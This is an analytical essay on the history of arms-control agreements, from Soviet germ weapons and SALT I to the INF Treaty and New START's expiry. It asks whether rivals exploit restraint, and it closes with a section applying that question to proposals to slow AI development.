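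Others see the program as a grave danger. A news account of the book, excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes plans for "waves of plagues to kill any survivors" of a nuclear war, and strains that are probably still in Russian military freezers. The program was dangerous because an epidemic can spread far beyond its target, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens in peacetime. When the Soviet state collapsed, it left behind dangerous cultures and thousands of people who knew how to work with them.

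But a program can be very dangerous without giving its owner an advantage. People worry most that the weapons would be used after a nuclear war had already destroyed both countries, and the American nuclear arsenal deterred that war whether or not the United States had germ weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had reasoned similarly about a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1949. No one has shown that the program won Moscow a concession or changed a Western military plan. The violation did damage trust in Soviet promises and in treaties that nobody can check.

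### The charges against Russia today

Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia has one now. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet program without dismantling it and is spending millions of dollars to modernize a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. The United States has imposed sanctions, but the two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

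The charge dates back to at least 2005, when Arms Control Today reported that Washington was accusing Moscow of continuing an offensive program, citing its secrecy and the former weapons officials who still held influential posts. Given the history, renovated buildings and a refusal to admit inspectors are suggestive, but they don't prove that anyone inside is making weapons. A state may also refuse inspectors to protect other secrets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and acknowledged that it might be better than people feared. Zilinskas was more worried by 2016, partly because Putin had written in 2012 about future weapons based on "genetic" principles and the defense minister had promised to carry out the tasks set in that article.

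The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said the five governments' laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. It accused Russia of breaching both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions. Russia called the claims "absurd insinuations" (Kyiv Post, *'Absurd Insinuations'*). If the finding is right, Russia broke the 1972 ban, but a single poisoning reveals little about whether it has germ weapons for war.

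In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's complaint procedure, alleging that the United States ran military biological work in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's Defense Ministry argued that newly declassified American documents supported the charge. The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous diseases, but the treaty allows such research for peaceful purposes. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* notes that the convention still has no verification mechanism, so neither side can force the other to open a laboratory.

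In autumn 2026 a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died of an unexplained infection. By mid-October Russian officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) reports that Washington told Moscow its silence went against its international health obligations. The complaint was about reporting a possible outbreak and did not allege weapons work.

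## Missile treaties: SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty

In the 1970s, the Soviet missile build-up worried American officials far more than Soviet germ weapons did, and almost all of it was legal. Much of it took place under SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), a pair of agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defenses against long-range missiles and had no end date. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a tube on a submarine, and each side could count the other's by satellite.

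The letter with which the Department of State (1972) submitted the agreements to Nixon gives the numbers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed outright | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed in exchange for scrapping older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
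| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |

The Soviet Union thus kept a lead of almost 650 launchers, some of them still under construction. The Nixon administration accepted this partly because the United States was ahead in warheads and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that both sides remained free to add warheads and bombers.

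### How the Soviets closed the warhead gap

Most missiles of the 1960s carried one warhead. By 1972 the United States was replacing some of them with missiles that carried several MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. The missile's top stage changes course slightly between releases, so each warhead falls on a different target. A silo counted as one launcher no matter how many warheads its missile carried. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, projected that the new Minuteman III would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new silos.

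The Soviets were about five years behind in MIRV technology, but their bigger missiles had more throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. The largest, the SS-18, could lift roughly seven times as much as a Minuteman III. Once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, they could fit more warheads on each missile than the Americans could. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) traces the deployments using papers that Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defense official, left to an American archive. The first Soviet MIRVed missiles entered service in 1974. The three new types carried four, six and eight warheads, and later versions of the SS-18 carried ten.

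Replacing 100 single-warhead missiles with six-warhead ones adds 500 warheads and no launchers. The Soviets were adding about that many warheads each year in the mid-1970s. By 1978–79 their MIRVed land-based missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads, while the whole American land-based force had about 2,200. The number of modern Soviet silos stayed at about 1,400. The United States still had more long-range warheads overall because it had so many on submarines.

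American negotiators had tried to restrict the size of Soviet missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but the Soviets refused to define "heavy". In an attached statement, the American side said it would count any missile as heavy if it was significantly larger than the biggest existing light one. Both sides agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, which still allowed a large increase in volume, since a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper holds 52 percent more. The Soviets then put the six-warhead SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced, into converted silos. This went against only the American statement, which the Soviets had never accepted, though some Americans called it cheating.

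This is a nearly pure case of permitted gain, but the Soviets probably did not owe it to the agreement. Soviet planners had settled the outline of their program by the early 1970s and wanted 6,200 to 6,500 land-based warheads by the early 1980s. Podvig thinks that internal factors, such as the cost of converting silos, limited the program, and that arms control may not have. If so, the Soviets would have had about as many warheads without the agreement. The United States gave up little. In its talking points, it said that it had no plans for more land-based launchers and conceded that perhaps the Soviets had none either. Those notes were meant to sell the agreement, but nothing in the later record contradicts them on this point.

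The United States could have tried harder to ban MIRVs while it was the only country that had them. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, blames the missed opportunity on a year's delay before the talks opened, during which the United States tested its MIRVs successfully. Pentagon opposition also mattered. The United States left MIRVs unrestricted because it was ahead in them, but within a few years it had lost its advantage in land-based warheads.

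### The window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze helped negotiate SALT I and later became its best-known critic. In 1976 he proposed judging the nuclear balance by the throw-weight each side would have left after a Soviet first strike. Over the next few years, he and others in the Committee on the Present Danger developed this into a warning about a "window of vulnerability".

Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American silos. By one common estimate, 210 of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles could destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. At ten warheads each, those 210 missiles carry enough for two per American silo. The surviving American submarines and bombers could destroy Soviet cities but not the remaining Soviet silos. If an American president attacked the cities, the Soviets would destroy American ones in return, so he might not retaliate at all. Soviet leaders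 would know this and push harder in a crisis without firing anything. The danger would last until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. Henry Kissinger lent the idea some support, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) took him to mean that five to seven dangerous years lay ahead.

The argument depends heavily on accuracy. If half of all warheads land within a distance e of the target, and a warhead destroys the silo when it lands within a distance r, then the chance that one warhead succeeds is

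P = 1 − 0.5^((r/e)²)

Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 meters, and every missile works. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a median miss distance of 220 to 280 meters. At 250 meters, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo and two have an 86 percent chance, so about 140 of 1,000 silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. But Soviet records in the Kataev papers give a median miss of 350 to 430 meters. At 400 meters, two warheads have only a 54 percent chance, and about 460 silos would survive. The Soviets measured these misses on a test range shorter than the distance to the United States, so the misses in a real attack would probably have been larger.

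Using the actual Soviet figures, Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Soviet silos were also vulnerable. In 1979 about 41 percent of them could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, while American analysts assumed that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 or more.

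Nitze's opponents had reason to doubt him even without the Soviet archives. American intelligence estimated that submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. No Soviet general could have been sure that an attack with thousands of warheads would go to plan, because no one had ever carried one out. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet strike was virtually impossible. It also recommended putting the new American MX missile into the same silos that were said to be vulnerable.

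Soviet leaders' intentions are harder to establish. Podvig points out that they spent heavily on mobile missiles, early warning and electronics that could survive a nuclear attack, and shelved a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. That looks like preparation for retaliation. He doesn't claim the program was benign, and a force built to retaliate could still frighten the other side. In Robert Powell's terms for relative gains, though, the Soviets had gained more warheads but not a usable threat of force. The gain mattered mainly in American politics, where it fed opposition to the follow-on treaty, SALT II, and helped justify the MX and Trident II missiles and Reagan's missile-defense program.

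### What Washington wanted from the ABM Treaty

Both sides looked for gaps, so the case only partly fits the picture of a cautious democracy facing an opportunistic rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (John D. Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes that governments pursue through arms control, each based on a theory of why wars happen.

- People who blame arms makers and military cultures want disarmament.
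- People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means limiting those weapons and leaving the rest.
- People who blame aggressive states want advantage, and use agreements to keep the peaceful states ahead.

Whether a treaty has failed depends on the purpose it is judged by, as in Schelling's example of missiles that can survive a surprise attack. People who want an advantage over a rival also tend to see treaties as temporary.

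Maurer finds both of the last two purposes in the Nixon administration. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the negotiations, thought missile defenses were dangerous and wanted to ban them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computers would eventually produce a far better defense than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard. That August the Senate approved its first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

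Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for two missile-defense sites at most, so they began to support a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. When the Senate looked friendlier in 1970, they asked instead for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets kept only their existing defense around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would never accept unequal terms. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites, and a later amendment cut this to one.

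The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defense, testing at agreed ranges, and withdrawal on six months' notice if a country's "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith's side had argued that a complete ban would be easier to verify, because any test would prove a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own test program.

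*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) puts more weight on weakness at home. After Vietnam, Congress was turning against military programs, and Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about SALT I but saw no better deal on offer. He pressed on where the agreements set no limits, pursuing the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Cameron also draws on Austin Long and Brendan Green, who argue that some American officials hoped such weapons would limit the damage in a nuclear war, and that officials also valued them as symbols. These officials expected allies and enemies to adjust their behavior to the nuclear balance even when both sides could destroy each other. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter."

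These accounts disagree about how much of the advantage-seeking was planned. Laird's changes of position followed the mood of the Senate so closely that the treaty's terms seem to reflect what Congress would fund more than a long-term design. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Cameron finds the same advantage-seeking in START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the US and Soviet arsenals. Each government used the phrase "strategic stability" to promote its own agenda.

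The United States at first gave up little in missile defense under the ABM Treaty. The Army finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and shut it down within months because Congress thought it was not worth the money. By the late 1990s, supporters of missile defense thought the technology was ready. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and the country then tested and deployed defenses rapidly. This was an open and lawful form of breakout by the side with the better technology, which had done its research while the treaty was in force.

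### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty. A nationwide missile defense needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build, while interceptors can be added more quickly. The negotiators therefore required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where it would be of little use for defending the interior.

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. Moscow said it would track satellites, which the ABM Treaty allowed. In January 1984, Washington formally accused the Soviets of violating the treaty, in the same report to Congress in which it accused them of making germ weapons. The Soviets replied that new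 American radars in Greenland and England also violated the treaty. In 1987 they let American congressmen tour the unfinished building.

The radar's military value was small. Its frequency suited early warning but was poor for guiding interceptors, nuclear explosions overhead would have blinded it, and the Soviets had placed no defenses around it. They most likely wanted to cover a gap through which American submarines in the North Pacific could attack, and chose an inland site because it was cheaper than building on permafrost in the far northeast. Still, it was reasonable to worry in 1983, because a radar like this would have been one of the first signs that the Soviets were preparing a nationwide defense.

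The dispute ended well for the United States. In 1988 Washington said it would conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to tear it down without conditions, and the next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty. It never operated. Iklé had doubted that anything milder than rearmament would deter or punish a violator, but the prospect of losing a new treaty they wanted was enough to make the Soviets give up the radar. Still, the settlement took six years and a reforming Soviet leader, and the same pressure might not have worked on Brezhnev.

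### A violator and an outsider

SALT I covered only missiles that could reach one superpower from the other. In the 1970s the Soviets began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded by preparing to deploy American missiles there while offering talks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated both the Soviet and the American missiles. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspections continued until 2001. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and Maurer observes that it bound only two countries.

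In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometers, below the 500 kilometers at which the ban began. In 2018 American intelligence officials said Russia had disguised the program by flying the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flying the same missile shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty let each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land at any range, so each test looked permissible by itself. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials reported one flight of more than 1,200 kilometers. If the reported distance is right, the American charge was correct.

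Russia gained something from the new missiles, since trucks are cheaper than ships and easier to hide. But it could already hit the same targets with legal missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and American officials thought it had fielded fewer than 100 of the new ones by early 2019. The United States responded slowly, spending more than four years trying to talk Russia back into compliance before leaving the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019.

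China, which had never signed the treaty, had meanwhile built the world's largest force of such missiles. In 2017 the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty. These missiles can reach American bases in Japan and Guam, and some can attack ships. Putin had made a similar complaint in 2007, protesting that several of Russia's neighbors were acquiring missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up.

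How much of China's gain came from American restraint depends on what the United States would have built without the treaty. China wanted the missiles mainly because of Taiwan and the American aircraft carriers and air bases nearby, and American land-based missiles would not have removed either reason. The American military planned to fight in the Pacific with aircraft, ships and submarines, and for most of the time the treaty was in force it showed little interest in ground-launched missiles there. Few Asian allies would have wanted to host them. Until about 2010, the treaty was probably only a small disadvantage to the United States in Asia. After that, the disadvantage is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon was looking for cheaper ways to threaten Chinese ships and the treaty kept it from testing the land-based missiles it banned.

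Events after the United States left the INF Treaty show roughly how fast it could respond. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometers 16 days after leaving, but this was an existing naval missile fired from a launcher on land. The Army first sent a working battery to Asia, to the Philippines, in April 2024, nearly five years after the withdrawal. China kept building its own missiles. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it dropped its voluntary pledge not to deploy such weapons first. Withdrawal let the United States compete with China, which the treaty had never bound, but it also let Russia, which had violated the treaty, field these missiles openly.

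### The end of New START

American officials gave a similar reason for letting New START lapse in February 2026. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (The Republic). According to RFE/RL, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had made the treaty unworkable by suspending its participation in 2023, and that China had made limits on two countries obsolete by expanding its stockpile from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

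China plainly gained while the treaty lasted, but it is hard to see how the treaty helped it. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the United States has more than 5,000 warheads in all. If Washington had deployed more of them, Beijing would have had at least as much reason to build its own. The ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads becomes a real constraint only if the United States decides it must be able to fight Russia and China at once, and needs more deployed warheads than that to do so.

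Both countries can load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which is the quickest way to exceed the old ceiling. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use its stored warheads and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

Nothing binding has replaced New START. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, confirms that Washington never answered Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits. On the eve of its expiry, the Russian foreign ministry declared both sides free to choose their next steps. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant found that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. In late September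 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable. China has long refused to negotiate over its arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi's published remarks did not mention that condition, but Trump said the same morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 American weapons.

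## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all five cases where a government held back, at least one rival took advantage. But the rivals gained very different amounts, and some gained only what they could have gained in an open race. In the sixth case, the hydrogen bomb, Truman rejected a proposal to hold back. The table gives two of the cases two rows each because the countries in them took different routes.

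| Case | Route to advantage | Evidence of exploitation | Time to detection | Response | Gain relative to the no-agreement baseline | Do historians agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties: Japan | Mostly permitted gain, some covert violation | Conclusive | Legal building was visible throughout | Little American building until 1934 | Probably none in battleships in the 1920s; uncertain in the 1930s | No |
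| Versailles: Germany | Covert violation | Conclusive | Partly known by 1926 | Almost none | Negative for over a decade | On the cheating, yes; on how much it helped Hitler, less so |
| Hydrogen bomb | A Soviet race during American restraint (hypothetical) | None possible | Weeks, for a test | 25 to 32 months, by York's estimate | At worst, the loss of a three-year American lead | Mostly that Stalin would have raced; not on whether it mattered |
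| Test moratorium | Breakout | Conclusive for breakout, weak for secret tests | None: Moscow announced it | Underground tests in two weeks, atmospheric tests in eight months | A few months of one-sided testing | Mostly |
| Test treaties since 1963 | Outsider gain; alleged covert violation | Conclusive for French and Chinese atmospheric tests, inconclusive for the alleged cheating | Unknown | Accusations, then better monitoring | None shown | Many experts reject the charges of the 1980s; the recent ones are unresolved |
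| Germ weapons | Covert violation | Conclusive | 4 years to the first sign, 14 to good evidence | Protests | Probably a wider lead in germ weapons, with no known benefit | On the violation, yes; on the motive, no |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Permitted gain, one clear violation | Conclusive | Satellites saw the silos and the unfinished radar | New American missiles; pressure until Moscow gave up the radar | Probably little | Not on Soviet intentions |
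| INF Treaty | Covert violation by Russia, outsider gain by China | Strong | Unclear; Washington accused Russia in 2014 | Years of talks, then withdrawal | Small for Russia; small for China until about 2010, then uncertain | Too early to say |

### What made exploitation harmful

Debates about verification concentrate on whether monitors can see the forbidden step, but visibility does a poor job of separating the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Biopreparat, the best-hidden program, cost the United States little in military terms, while Britain and France knew enough about German rearmament to act years before it became dangerous. Robert Kaufman does argue that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington treaty, as Downs and colleagues report. But the extra tonnage in Japan's cruisers was small next to what Japan built legally. (Downs and colleagues also list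 the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, although Japan laid it down after the limits had lapsed.)

Near-certain detection does not always deter violations. When the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the Soviets built one at Krasnoyarsk anyway because they expected a response they could tolerate.

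The size of the leader's margin mattered more, as long as it consisted of existing forces that the rival's gain could not threaten, such as American submarines and bombers during the missile build-up of the 1970s. America's much larger economy between the wars did not qualify, because turning it into a fleet took years. The United States had nuclear weapons in every case after 1945, so these cases cannot show whether a large margin would protect a country without them.

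How fast the complying side could restart depends on whether restarting means a first test or a usable force. In both 1961 and 2019 the United States carried out a first test within about two weeks, but after leaving the INF Treaty it took almost five years to send a missile battery to Asia. The time to a usable force matters more, and it was longest for the interwar navies.

The last factor is political willingness to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy asked the same 12 questions about each of four cases of cheating and concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of the four, the violator cared more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the two sides began equally determined and the Americans held out longer, though the institute admits that the Soviets might have kept resisting without Gorbachev.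 The institute also concludes that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than those among many. That may be true, but Krasnoyarsk is the only one of its four cases in which enforcement succeeded.

Exploitation did the most harm when the complying side was slow to rebuild and reluctant to try, and the rival was gaining forces it could use to start a war. The case of Germany in the 1930s fits this description, and Japan's fits it less exactly. Exploitation did much less harm where Washington could respond quickly or had forces that made a quick response unnecessary.

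Two cases fit the pattern badly. The Soviet germ-weapons program should have been dangerous, since it was detected slowly and met almost no response, but it gave Moscow no known leverage, probably because of the American nuclear arsenal. Japan fits badly for the opposite reason. Its gains should have been easy to offset, since they were mostly legal and visible and its rival was far richer.

The pattern is also only suggestive. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and the table's eight rows, one of them hypothetical, are too few to isolate the effect of any single factor.

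### What archives and witnesses can establish

American analysts knew too little about the Soviet germ weapons and overrated the Soviet missiles. In 1974 they put the median miss of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 meters at best. Two years later an outside panel, Team B, argued that this underrated Soviet accuracy, and later estimates used about 400 meters. The Soviet records that Podvig used give 650 to 700 meters, so the revision made the estimate less accurate. Some projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, but Podvig's figures for 1985 add up to about 6,450.

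Archives also have gaps. Podvig's records come from the papers of one official, Kataev. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) quotes Podvig's description of them as copies of official documents and notes from the time. They are much better evidence of a missile's accuracy than a satellite photograph, but they contain only what Kataev selected. Historians have even less evidence about the germ-weapons program.

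Witnesses are usually more reliable about what they did than about why their leaders wanted it. Defectors could describe the Soviet biological weapons laboratories in detail but had to guess at the war plans. Senior Soviet officers said after the Cold War that their country had not sought the ability to win by striking first. They had an obvious motive to say so, and Podvig thinks such testimony needs supporting documents.

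We can still learn from interviews what people feared. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet veterans recall that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. American critics of SALT drew similarly alarming conclusions from the Soviet force.

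Some motives remain unclear even after the archives open. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) recalls that he and a co-author spent several years studying Cold War crises, using archives in four countries and interviews with many former officials. They still found no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their most important decisions.

### Judging what would have happened

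No document can show how a race would have gone if it never took place, so every no-agreement baseline is a counterfactual, a claim about a history that did not happen. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for judging such claims, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, discusses one by one:

1. Say clearly what changes in the imagined history and what result should follow.
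2. Connect the two with assumptions that are consistent with each other and with the imagined change.
3. Alter as few well-established historical facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule).
4. Make the connecting assumptions consistent with well-established theory.
5. Make them consistent with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Work out what else would be true if the assumptions held, and check that against other evidence.

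The minimal-rewrite rule weakens the claim that without the naval treaties the United States would have stayed far ahead of Japan. The smallest change that removes the Washington treaty is probably a Japanese refusal. Japan's admirals wanted 70 percent of American strength, and the delegation could easily have gone home when it didn't get it. But Congress would still have been tired of war and unwilling to pay for ships. Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, classes the British and American cuts between the wars as "unilateral neglect", meaning that a government decides not to spend on defense. A much larger American fleet would also require a change in the mood of Congress, and that change may explain the fleet better than the missing treaty does.

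A weaker form of the claim still holds. Lebow warns that a change in one part of history tends to cause others, and a Japanese walkout might have made Congress more willing to fund the navy. But each added step makes the whole story less likely. The argument that Japan would not have attacked Pearl Harbor if there had been no treaty depends on three steps. A walkout would have to persuade Congress to pay for more ships, the navy would have to build enough of them, and the ships would have to deter Japan's leaders. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is about 34 percent. The same arithmetic applies to hopeful stories, such as the one in which American restraint leads Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree never to build the hydrogen bomb.

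Knowing the outcome distorts judgment too. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. The questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw much more room for a different outcome when answering the second. People who look back at the naval treaties from Pearl Harbor are likely to make a similar mistake.

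Historians also disagree about which alternatives are worth considering. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) contrasts Niall Ferguson, who would allow only options people considered at the time, with Paul Schroeder, who would include ones they overlooked. York's alternative history of the hydrogen bomb passes Ferguson's test, since Truman's advisers had recommended against developing the weapon. Bundy's alternative, a ban on thermonuclear tests, is a borderline case because Fermi and Rabi came close to proposing it, but no official studied it before Truman decided.

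Levy warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which writers construct to support what they already believe. Lebow doubts that the fourth and fifth standards can prevent this, because scholars of international relations have no generally accepted theories to appeal to. Writers who disagree about whether treaties lull democracies will arrive at different baselines. Levy proposes testing competing counterfactuals against each other. Most polemics about arms control don't attempt this, though Fisk's panel came close in 1961 with its three cases for nuclear testing.

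### What the record leaves out

Governments choose which agreements to sign, so the signed agreements are not a fair sample of those they might have signed. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713. It argues that states sign nothing when they confidently expect a rival to cheat in secret, but become willing to risk an agreement with close monitoring when political upheaval in the rival country makes them less sure what it will do. If that is right, the record contains little evidence about the agreements that critics fear most, because nobody signed them.

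States also avoid agreements that demand much of them. Downs and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model of two countries that cut tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They consider the 1970s missile agreements shallow and note that SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

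Successful cheating may also never be discovered, which makes restraint look safer than it is. Even a 1978 government report meant to calm critics of SALT conceded that some cheating might go undetected, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. The germ-weapons program could have stayed obscure much longer if the Soviet Union had survived and its scientists had not left the country.

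Official lists of violations can err the other way. In December 1983 an advisory committee told President Reagan that the Soviet Union had committed "material breaches" of half of its 26 arms agreements (Time, *A report on arms infractions*). Washington's accusations in those years were right about the germ weapons but never proven about the oversized nuclear tests, and a simple count gives both the same weight.

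Many of the people who wrote this history also took part in it. York ran a weapons laboratory before he argued that restraint would have been safe, and Nitze helped negotiate SALT I before he warned about where it was leading. They knew things that outsiders did not, but they also had past decisions to defend or regret.

### The best case for each side

People who think rivals usually exploit restraint can point out that rivals did so in every case where restraint took effect. The National Institute for Public Policy concedes that its sample of four violations may be skewed, but says that agreements nobody violated are rare. It also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that rivals can achieve real arms control only when they don't need it.

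This side can also explain the harmless outcomes. After 1945 the United States could withstand being exploited because no Soviet gain could cancel its nuclear arsenal. Between the wars the complying countries had no such protection, and exploitation contributed to a disaster. A government whose lead is its main protection should therefore be more worried by the 1930s than reassured by the Cold War.

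People who think critics overstate the danger can accept that exploitation is common but question how much it achieved. Germ weapons are the only case in which a rival probably finished much further ahead than it would have in an open race, and it gained no known benefit from that lead. An agreement can also be worth having even if it is broken. Burns notes violations of the Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes, but still ranks it among the most successful American agreements because it made both sides safer and saved them a great deal of money.

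Restraint can also favor the leader. According to Cameron, McNamara told the Senate that the 1963 test ban could increase American nuclear superiority because Americans were better at testing underground. Rivals also don't cheat at a constant rate. A State Department review of American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020 found that Moscow alternated between aggressive violation and periods of better compliance. But this more hopeful reading depends heavily on estimates of what would have happened without an agreement, which are especially uncertain for Japan in the 1930s and for China's missiles since 2010.

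## The catch-up objection to limits on AI

The fear that a rival will exploit restraint is now a leading argument against slowing the development of AI. The current dispute began in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, and wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Amodei has since published a second essay, which also proposes a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s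 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

### Why critics expect China to gain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why Beijing would want international controls. The first is that it "intends to cheat": American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. The second is that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They doubt inspectors could help, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to data centers.

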